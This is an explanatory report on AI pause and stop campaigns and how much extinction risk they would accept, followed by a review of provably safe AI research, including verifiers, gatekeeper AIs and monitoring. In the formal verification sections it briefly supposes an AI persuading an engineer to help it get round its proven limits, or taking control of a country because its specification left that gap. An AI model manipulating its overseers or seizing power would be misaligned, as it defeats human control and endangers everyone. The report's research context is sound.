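# Pause and Stop Campaigns and the Question of Acceptable AI Extinction Risk, 2023–2025

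## What are the pause and stop campaigns, and what would zero tolerance mean?

Since 2023, several campaign groups have asked governments to halt or ban the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI. All of them worry about *extinction risk*, the probability that AI causes the death of all humans, but their demands differ. PauseAI wants a *pause*, a halt to building more powerful general AI until a stated condition is met. Stop AI wants a *permanent ban*, with no condition for lifting it. ControlAI wants lawmakers to prohibit *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

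None of these demands, on its own, shows how much risk the campaigners would accept. One person may march against a new AI system because it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, but accept it if the developers reduced that chance to one in a billion. Another may object to any risk above zero. They could campaign together for years without noticing this disagreement, but it determines whether better safety research could ever end their protest.

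### The events of 2023 and the groups

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center hoped that a short statement would make it easier to voice concern about the gravest risks and would let experts see how many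 others shared that concern.

Campaigners still cite that sentence. PauseAI prints it on its home page, and ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, an explainer for the public, also quotes it. It gives little support for a strict rule because it contains no probability and no demand to stop, and the company heads who signed it went on building AI. Mitigating a risk means making it smaller, and governments live with some risk of pandemic and nuclear war every year.

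Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold to do so, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group wants to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, "until we can prove it's safe" and can keep it under democratic control. A year after its founding, it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. It took its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, and the Institute is now its largest single funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

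PauseAI US is a separate organisation, which PauseAI lists as a California non-profit registered in January 2024. Its head is Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who previously worked on wild animal welfare. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, she describes its aim as an international treaty to pause frontier development until there is representative oversight and further work "can be done safely". That is close to the Dutch group's wording, but each organisation writes its own texts, so a statement from one is not proof of the other's position.

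Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in California in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI over tactics. They wanted civil disobedience that broke the law, which PauseAI rules out, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The group says it is nonviolent and that it removed both founders in 2025. Stop AI's official proposal is for governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but Stop AI uses it for anything smarter than a human.

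ControlAI was set up in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. Its *About Us* describes a non-profit, led by its founder, Andrea Miotti, that drafts bills, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies policymakers directly. It holds no demonstrations. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI says it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year and has a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) puts the coalition at 125, sixteen months after about three full-time advisers started with no contacts.

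### Zero tolerance and its neighbours

*Zero tolerance* is the rule that forbids an activity if it has any chance of causing extinction, whatever its benefits. Some existing laws are of this type. Under the Delaney Clause, enacted by the US Congress in 1958 and now in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, no food additive counts as safe once appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. Four other positions can lead to the same demand to stop and are easily mistaken for zero tolerance.

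A *risk threshold* is a stated probability above which a rule forbids an activity and below which the rule may allow it. A very low threshold, such as one in a million, will feel like zero tolerance to anyone whose system is far riskier than that, but it gives builders a target they could in principle meet.

Under a *proof standard*, developers may not proceed until they have shown safety to a stated degree of confidence. For example, the ordinary American rule for food additives, which is in the same paragraph of the U.S. Code as the Delaney Clause, requires the regulator to refuse an additive unless the data establish that its use "will be safe". The strictness of such a rule depends on the confidence it requires. A rule requiring 99.9% confidence in safety allows a risk of up to 0.1%, and one requiring 99.9999% allows a risk of up to one in a million. Only a rule requiring 100% confidence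 allows no risk, and it forbids everything that zero tolerance forbids.

Many campaigners argue simply that the present risk is too high. PauseAI's *FAQ* includes a thought experiment about whether you would board a new aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. Most people would not, but most will board an ordinary flight knowing that aeroplanes sometimes crash. Someone can therefore reject a 14% risk without rejecting every risk above zero.

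The *consent argument* holds that companies may not expose people to a risk of death, however small, without their agreement. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 essay by two PauseAI leaders, da Rui and Fournes, makes a version of this argument, objecting that the race to build such systems goes on "without the world's consent". The argument is close to zero tolerance because it applies to risks of any size. But agreement would remove the objection, whereas zero tolerance would rule out the risk even if all of humanity voted to accept it.

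### One in ten, one in 10,000, one in a billion

Suppose, unrealistically, that everyone knows three new systems carry extinction risks of 10%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 800 million, 800,000 and eight. For illustration only, the table uses a threshold of one in a million and a proof standard of 99.9% confidence.

| Position | Risk of 10% | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in a billion |
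|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Very low risk threshold | Stop | Stop | May go ahead |
| Proof standard | Stop | Go ahead, once developers have shown it | Go ahead, once developers have shown it |
| Present risk is too high | Stop | Argument may lapse | Argument lapses |
| Consent argument | Stop, unless people agree | Stop, unless people agree | Stop, unless people agree |

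At 10%, nearly every entry in the column is "stop". A document about systems that its authors consider very dangerous is therefore compatible with all five positions, which differ only at small probabilities.

Under the proof standard, a system whose risk really is one in a billion must stay switched off if its builders cannot demonstrate that the risk is that low. The standard therefore treats a safe system that nobody understands more strictly than a threshold would, and a risky but well-understood system more leniently than zero tolerance would.

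Under the consent argument, whether a system can go ahead depends on whose agreement counts. If a treaty or a parliamentary vote is enough, even the 10% system could go ahead, which no other position in the table allows. If every living person must agree, one refusal would block even the one-in-a-billion system, so in practice the argument amounts to zero tolerance.

American judges have ruled on something similar to the last column. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration approved Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye that caused cancer in laboratory animals, because a panel of scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to people at one in 19 billion at most. The agency proposed to disregard any risk below one in a million, which would have replaced zero tolerance with a threshold. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit refused "with some reluctance" because the version of the Delaney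 Clause that covers colourings had no exception for trivial risks. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about pesticides in processed food, the Ninth Circuit applied the original clause to carcinogens "regardless of the degree of risk involved". Lawmakers and regulators have still allowed exceptions. A 1996 law removed pesticide residues from the clause's reach, and regulators have accepted traces of a carcinogenic impurity in an additive that does not itself cause cancer, as the Center for Research on Ingredient Safety explained in *Food & Ingredient Safety* (2021).

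A zero-tolerance rule for AI could forbid much more than the Delaney Clause, its counterpart in food law. The Delaney Clause applies only after a test has shown that a substance causes cancer. Nobody can run such a test for human extinction, so a rule for AI would have to rely on estimates or on the mere possibility of disaster, which is very hard to rule out for any powerful technology.

### Questions to put to the documents

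Campaign texts rarely keep to one position. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI places the "burden of proof regarding absolute safety" on developers, which is a 100% standard of proof. It also cites a survey figure of 19% for the risk of extinction, which supports the argument that present risk is too high. It then accuses OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives", which is close to the consent argument. Three questions help identify which of these arguments a given document relies on.

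A campaign would clearly hold a zero-tolerance position if it said that it rejects any probability of extinction above zero. Campaigners who believe the risk is large have little reason to say this, since they do not need to argue about tiny risks. They make similar but weaker statements instead. PauseAI, for instance, points out that no AI safety researcher in the surveys it draws on puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 0%. Someone who would accept a small risk could also make this point, since it is only a claim that the risk exists.

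The wording of a campaign's demand can determine whether developers could meet its condition for going ahead while some risk remains. People call bridges and medicines safe although both occasionally kill, so a demand for "safe" AI may leave room for some risk. A demand for proof that AI will "stay safe forever", in Stop AI's phrase, seems to leave none.

*Does it weigh the costs of stopping?* Under zero tolerance, those costs don't matter. In the dye case, the D.C. Circuit recognized that this can make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million risk might switch to a poisonous one with a one-in-10-million risk, which the court called a clear loss for safety. If a document compares the danger of building AI with the danger or loss from not building it, its argument doesn't rest on zero tolerance. Leaving out the costs is weaker evidence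 about which standard a document uses, because an author who puts the risk at 10% or more may think the costs too small to mention.

The answers also depend on the kind of text. Official proposals deserve the most weight because an organisation chooses their wording, puts its name to them and asks governments to act on them. Any conditions and exceptions should therefore appear there.

A slogan without exceptions is poor evidence that the policy behind it has none, because slogans are meant to rally supporters. Someone who held any of the positions in the table could support the banner on PauseAI's home page, "Don't let AI companies gamble with our future". Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand.

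Personal remarks vary most. When Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI in October 2024, it said in its press release that a small group could "very easily stop" the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading entrances. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers wrote more modestly that a small blockade could be a thorn in OpenAI's side, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. An organiser knows the group from inside, while someone who posts in its forums may not. After an attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, attention turned to 34 messages that the suspect had left on PauseAI's public Discord chat server; the group told Goldman that he had never been a member. A leader's remark is better evidence of a group's position than a forum post, and may be more candid than a text meant for ministers. It can help clarify an ambiguous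 clause in an official proposal, but it cannot overrule a clear one.

Endorsements also need careful reading. ControlAI's home page quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, who support the campaign but did not write its policy. Russell wants regulation that "reduces the risk to an acceptable level", which implies a threshold. Yampolskiy believes that people cannot control what they cannot comprehend, and he may well doubt that any acceptable level is achievable.

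## What does PauseAI say must happen before a pause ends?

PauseAI sets out its official demand in the PauseAI Proposal, a web page that it has revised several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked governments to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 until people "know how to build them safely" and can ensure democratic control over them. The pause would therefore have no fixed length.

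### The treaty, the agency and the limits

PauseAI wants countries to agree on the pause at a summit and write it into a treaty. The treaty would create an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size. PauseAI's example is one billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns during training. That is small compared with even OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, which had 1.5 billion. Developers would need approval again before putting a model to use.

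A stricter rule would cover general-purpose models that pass any one of three limits:

- more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- more than 10^25 FLOPs of training, where a FLOP is a single arithmetical operation;
- capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's.

The treaty would allow training these models only "if their safety can be guaranteed". Inspectors would look for secret training by tracking chips, visiting data centres and monitoring energy use. PauseAI considers this feasible because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips.

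PauseAI requires no guarantee for models below its limits, so where it sets them is some evidence of how much risk it accepts. In its FAQ, PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would stay legal and that most of the next models will probably not threaten humanity's existence. PauseAI also has a web page on how a pause could fail, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* In an undated and apparently early version of that page, PauseAI proposed only the 10^25 limit and admitted that it could not be certain the limit was safe. On the current page, it uses all three limits and explains that the capabilities limit is meant to catch smaller models that may be dangerous.

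A campaigner with zero tolerance for risk might also exempt systems below some limit, since no agency can inspect every computer. But that campaigner would regard the exemption as a regrettable gap, whereas PauseAI offers it as a reassurance. It is less reassuring now, because PauseAI wrote it when GPT-4 was the model people worried about. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4, and the same limits would now stop work on the successor to every leading model.

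### Six wordings of the safety condition

PauseAI has worded the safety condition in at least six ways. The loosest is in *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, which the group wrote before the May 2024 summit. In a second undated version of the page on how a pause could fail, PauseAI asked for a "good enough consensus".

| Condition for resuming | Where PauseAI uses it | Could some risk remain? |
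|---|---|---|
| "if their safety can be guaranteed" | Treaty measures in the proposal, 2024 and 2025 | No, if read literally |
| "provably safe" | FAQ and the page on how a pause could fail | Depends on what counts as proof |
| "know how to build them safely" | Opening line of the proposal, 2024 and 2025 | Yes |
| "broad consensus" that people know how | Current page on how a pause could fail | Yes |
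| "good enough consensus" that people know how | Undated version of the same page | Yes |
| "until the risks are better understood" | Page on the Seoul summit | Yes, even a large one |

A developer who showed that a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would not, strictly speaking, have guaranteed its safety. But the proposal's opening line allows a small risk, as the word "safe" does in everyday use. PauseAI uses both phrases in the same short document and seems to treat them as equivalent.

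"Provably safe" could be as strict as the first phrase or as loose as the second, because "proof" can mean a mathematical proof, which leaves no doubt about its theorem, or the kind used in a courtroom or an engineering review, which leaves a little. The FAQ doesn't define the term. On its page about how a pause could fail, PauseAI also writes of waiting until "we can prove AI can be built safely". That would require proof that a safe method exists, but not that every system built with it is safe.

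PauseAI's earlier wording called for a "good enough consensus" that people knew how to develop *aligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend, however powerful it became. "Good enough" described the agreement, and the safety standard itself was demanding, so the phrase does not show that PauseAI accepts some risk. The current wording calls for broader agreement on a narrower point, that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. PauseAI did not specify in either version whether the agreement must be among researchers, governments or the public.

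Researchers could satisfy the literal Seoul wording by establishing that the risk of extinction was 30%. PauseAI cannot have meant that, because on the same page it asks governments to keep AI below superhuman level until people know how to build superhuman AI safely. This slip suggests that any single phrase from its campaign pages is weak evidence of its position.

The treaty measures deserve more weight than those pages, and their wording is the strictest of the six. They ask for a guarantee, which is the best evidence in PauseAI's own writing that it would accept no risk. This evidence is not conclusive, because PauseAI sets a standard of proof without specifying the level of confidence or the test that "guaranteed" requires. The agency would have to supply both. In a 2026 account of its work, PauseAI UK describes the agency as responsible for determining when developers can safely build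 more powerful systems. Safety would then be a judgement for officials, as it is when they license a medicine or a reactor.

Even a lenient agency would find the standard hard to apply, because developers must meet it before training starts. PauseAI points out that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Tests on the finished model would come too late, so the assurance would have to come from understanding how the training method works.

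### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) called the pause "temporary" and set the limit for its strict rule by a test score instead of a comparison with GPT-4. The rule would cover any model that developers expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the limit hardly changed, but officials could check it more easily.

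PauseAI's proposed route to a treaty changed more. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty negotiated at a summit in the usual way. By February 2025, after three AI safety summits had produced no binding agreement, it wanted a faster procedure that involved both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It still required a safety guarantee and democratic control.

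Democratic control is a separate condition from safety. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that even if people could build controllable, safe AI, they should do so only under strong democratic control, because a superintelligence would give too much power to any one company or country. Like the consent argument, this condition concerns who holds power.

PauseAI did not explain in the 2024 and 2025 versions what would count as democratic control. PauseAI (2026) partly explained it in the April 2026 version. A sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. PauseAI UK offers two reasons for the veto. Countries that feared missing out on the benefits of AI could use it to bargain for a fair share, and democracies could use it to stop an authoritarian government from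 deploying AI to oppress its own people. Because only a large group of governments could use the veto, one country or one unwilling person could not block a system that the rest of the world wanted.

The veto fits poorly with the deployment rule in the earlier versions, which would let developers release a model only if evaluators found no dangerous capabilities in it. PauseAI lists manipulating people, planning strategically and writing code as examples of such capabilities. Any superhuman AI would have all three, so the rule, read literally, would permanently bar its deployment, however well aligned it was. PauseAI probably means capabilities that remain dangerous after all safeguards, since the same versions provide for deploying a controllable superintelligence.

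### If alignment proves unsolvable

In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, PauseAI warns that researchers may never solve the *alignment problem*, how to build aligned AI, and that it may have no solution. "In that case," PauseAI writes, "we should never allow training of such systems." This is the closest the proposal comes to a permanent ban. On its values page, PauseAI similarly says it wants people to develop AI in a way that benefits humanity "or not at all".

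The word "never" is consistent with the document's call for a temporary pause, because any rule of the form "not until" implies "never" if its condition is never met. The clause therefore adds no new prohibition. A learner who keeps failing the driving test will never drive alone, but that doesn't mean the licensing office tolerates no accidents. In their 2026 essay, da Rui and Fournes similarly write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control.

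Whether this consequence amounts to zero tolerance depends on what "unsolvable" means. If no method could bring the risk of extinction below 10%, someone with a risk threshold of one in a million would also say "never", as would most people who think the present risk is too high. If a method could bring the risk down to one in a billion but not to zero, the person with the threshold would go ahead, while someone who insisted on a literal guarantee would still refuse, in effect applying zero tolerance.

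PauseAI does not separate these cases because it writes as if researchers either solve alignment or fail, with nothing in between. Its FAQ and other pages describe a world in which nobody can yet control a superintelligence, which is much closer to the first case, so the clause reads more naturally as a refusal to go ahead while a serious danger remains. Still, an official who took "guaranteed" literally could use the clause to permanently ban a system with a one-in-a-billion risk, because PauseAI has written no exception for very small risks or very large benefits.

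### Weighing the costs of a pause

PauseAI's page on how a pause could fail is the clearest evidence against reading the group as tolerating no risk of extinction. PauseAI writes there that people might miss out on the benefits of AI if a pause came before the risks were large enough, and that "we need to balance the risks with the costs of pausing". It then judges that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe soon is already large enough. This reasoning implies a threshold, although PauseAI does not say where it lies. If the group tolerated no risk, any chance of extinction would be large enough to justify a pause, so no pause could come too early.

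PauseAI similarly advises supporters, in its *Theory of Change*, to tell people that there is a "significant chance" of AI going wrong soon and that this should be enough to act on. It also recommends citing the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a grave harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Some strict forms of that principle come close to zero tolerance of risk, but a campaigner who held one of them would not need the chance to be significant to justify acting.

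PauseAI also worries about pausing for too long. It credits this worry to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who fears that concern about AI might go too far. PauseAI warns that if all AI development became taboo or illegal, humanity would never enjoy its benefits and might face other existential risks that AI could have helped it avoid. The group therefore proposes stating in advance that development should resume once provably safe AI can be built, and banning only the largest general models until then.

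PauseAI weighs the downsides of a pause when deciding whether one should begin, but its condition for ending the pause does not loosen as those downsides grow. Developers would have to prove as much after fifty years without new frontier models as on the first day, so critics could argue that the pause would never end.

They might have to prove more because of what researchers call *hardware overhang*. From 2006 to 2021, chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years. If that rate continued during a pause, performance per dollar would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty, and developers could train far more powerful models as soon as the pause ended. PauseAI would also pause the relevant hardware improvements, and would keep the pause in force until people knew how to build safe AI on whatever hardware existed by then.

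The plan has one exception that could help end the pause. Many researchers believe they can learn to align powerful systems only by working on increasingly powerful ones, so a complete halt might also stop the research that would justify lifting it. PauseAI would therefore let the agency approve certain training runs, provided that "we can assure their safety". The exception is useful only if this assurance can be weaker than the proof required to end the pause, because researchers would otherwise need the answer before they could study the problem. Accepting a weaker assurance would mean that PauseAI already accepts some risk for the sake of learning. If safety cannot be assured, the group suggests that people could try to enhance their own intelligence with other technologies.

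PauseAI warns that a badly designed pause might be worse than none, for example if one country stopped and a less careful one reached AGI first. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of its proposal, which says that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now". But the warning shows that PauseAI judges a pause by its effect on the total danger, whereas a strict zero-tolerance rule would forbid the risky activity regardless of what others will do.

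PauseAI does not reject every probability of extinction above zero in either the 2024 or the 2025 version, and such a rule would be incompatible with its reasons for starting a pause. A zero-risk rule could apply only to ending the pause, and only if the agency took "guaranteed" to mean certain.

### PauseAI US and the national chapters

PauseAI is a federation with chapters in Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere, but PauseAI US is not part of it. PauseAI UK takes its main policy goal from the international proposal and says that it generally leaves the details of draft treaties to other organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It also campaigns for more modest measures. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that criticised Google DeepMind for failing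 to keep its safety commitments, and in 2026 it began to campaign for a law on liability for harm caused by AI. Neither measure would halt AI development, but campaigners could support both as a first step, whatever their attitude to extinction risk.

PauseAI US relies on the international proposal as well. In an appeal for donations in November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) wrote that its protests and its lobbying both promote that text. When it describes the demand in its own words, however, it tends to choose milder ones:

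- On the volunteering site Idealist, PauseAI US wants a pause "until it is safe to proceed".
- On a page for donors, PauseAI US wants one "until it can be done safely".
- In an advertisement for local organisers, PauseAI US calls for a treaty against smarter-than-human AI "until we know how to make it safe".

None of these phrases requires a guarantee or a proof. The most revealing wording is in PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), a plan to send books, letters and policy ideas to about 600 American politicians. It describes the aim as an indefinite global pause "until we can be confident that the technology is safe for humanity", and people can be confident without being certain. But the phrase appears in a short biography of Holly Elmore, and the plan directs readers to the international proposal for concrete steps, so the wording is weak evidence of a different policy.

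When lobbying, PauseAI US compares AI with industries that governments already regulate. Felix De Simone, its organising director, had spoken to 16 congressional offices by November 2024. In the discussion below the appeal, he recommended presenting a pause as "pro-safe innovation" and comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power. Regulators allow aeroplanes and reactors to operate at a low but real risk, so a politician who accepted the comparison would expect AI development to resume under similar rules. De Simone also describes superintelligence to these offices as a "doomsday device" that could end the world no matter who built it. That description applies to a machine nobody can control, which campaigners of every kind would refuse to build.

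Protest material is usually too short to include a condition for resuming development. On one flyer, PauseAI calls on governments to enforce a worldwide pause on the race to superintelligence without saying when it should end. The one-line protest summaries on the group's website also leave this out. When PauseAI marched in London, it asked the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly. In Brussels in February 2026, it asked the European Union to open negotiations for a treaty to pause frontier development. In Amsterdam in December 2025, it urged the Dutch government and ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce advanced chips, to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence. The word "pause", which appears in all of these except the Amsterdam summary, implies that development may one day resume.

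## What risk would remain in an AI proved safe?

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used *formal verification* to prove that programs and chips do what their designers intended. They write down exactly what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input, while testing can cover only some inputs. The proof covers only what they wrote down. For example, a proof that an electronic lock never opens without the right code doesn't rule out a burglar forcing the door with a crowbar. Researchers who hope to prove AI safe therefore have to describe much more of the world mathematically.

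### From certainty to bounds on risk

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should run only as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would check the proof and refuse to run any program without one. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People could trust the result because a proof is hard to find but easy to check, and one existing checker is only 300 lines long.

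Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has a finite number of possible states, they reasoned, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way. An AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. But a proof covers only the machine as the mathematics describes it. If that description leaves out the engineer who maintains the machine, an AI could persuade the engineer to help it without contradicting any theorem.

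Tegmark and Omohundro seem to accept that an AI proved safe could still carry some risk, though they often write as if proof would remove all of it. They compare their scheme to the approval of new medicines, which can have dangerous side effects, and their list of unsolved problems includes proving that bad outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits".

Such limits became central the following year, when both men joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts besides the AI itself:

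- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

One proposed example is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would require it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. The verifier would show that the risk of a harmful use stays below a chosen limit.

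In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a *policy*, the AI's rule for choosing actions. This number could be the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates it, and the system passes if the result lies in a "permissible set". Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable risk, ideally through collective deliberation, so the framework is compatible with either zero tolerance or a risk threshold.

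*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. That limit can be zero, but only "relative to the world model". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "guaranteed" in a similarly broad way, covering both systems certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

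Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers have since used better theory to cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, but not to zero.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A verifier proves that an AI has at most a 1 in a million chance of causing harm if the world model is correct. There is a 1% chance that the model omits something relevant, in which case the chance of harm is 10%. The total risk is then at most:

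0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The total risk is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure on the certificate. The possible gap in the model accounts for 99.9% of it. The table shows how the total changes if researchers improve the proof, the model or both.

| Proved limit if the model is right | Chance that the model has a gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
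| Zero | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

A perfect proof does little to reduce the risk if the model it relies on is doubtful. To bring the total risk down to one in a million, the researchers would need a perfect proof and 99.999% confidence in their model.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend building doubts about the model into the model itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the doubts grow. In this example, the certificate would then give a limit of about 1 in 1,000. That would describe the risk more accurately, but the AI would be no safer. The 1% and the 10% would still be estimates, because nobody can prove how likely they are to have overlooked something.

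The risk of failure also grows over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. An AI that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the AI takes one step a minute, this lower bound is 99.9% after a day but only 59% after a year. They therefore suggest verifying an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

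The specification can also be wrong. An AI that provably never injures anyone might still take control of a country without violence if its designers forgot to forbid that. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an approximate definition of harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a powerful system searches for the best way to satisfy it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Most of the published criticism is about the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of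 the risk to software, so about 80% would remain even if the software were perfect.

Dickson expects living things to be much harder to model than spacecraft. He argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life was at the limit of what they could do.

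*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, argues that a safety model has to be correct but need not be exact. A model that correctly predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without giving the actual temperature. A verifier could also compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

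This answers the claim that a complete simulation is necessary, but the proof would still depend on biologists being right about how viruses enter cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework but declined to be a co-author, doubts that biologists know enough. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that biological proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

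Dickson also accuses the framework's supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. That is a fair reading of some passages by Tegmark and Omohundro, but not of the 2024 framework, which explicitly allows for limits above zero. The co-author's reply says the approach does not promise "100% safety", and recommends monitoring the AI in use and handing control to a simpler backup system if events depart from the model. In a comment under the reply, Hatfield-Dodds objected that such monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He has a point about the word "guarantee", but the recommendation also shows that supporters expect their models to be wrong sometimes.

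A more serious limitation for the campaigns is that the framework covers only some kinds of AI. The co-author considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular people do, and for chatbots, because nobody can formally define safe conversation. It is also not meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new laws of physics. The kind of system that campaigners most want to stop, a superintelligence that talks to people and does its own science, could be excluded on all three grounds.

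Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), makes the related objection that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem to be completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in their approach these are written down so that a regulator can challenge them.

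*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also proves that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every system that follows the rules if the systems can be arbitrarily complex. Developers could still prove that particular systems are safe, perhaps by keeping them simple, so the theorem does not establish Stop AI's stronger claim that proof is impossible. But under any fixed verifier, a standard that required proof would keep some safe systems switched off permanently.

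### What researchers are now trying to prove

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep another AI within agreed limits and prove that it was unlikely to cause serious harm. ARIA planned to demonstrate this in a field such as balancing an electricity grid, in order to persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Even then, Dalrymple aimed to reduce the risk from rogue AI "to an acceptable level", which implies a threshold above zero.

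The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' systems were improving so fast that ARIA no longer needed to train specialised ones. ARIA decided to expand its work on tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

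His successor as director, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

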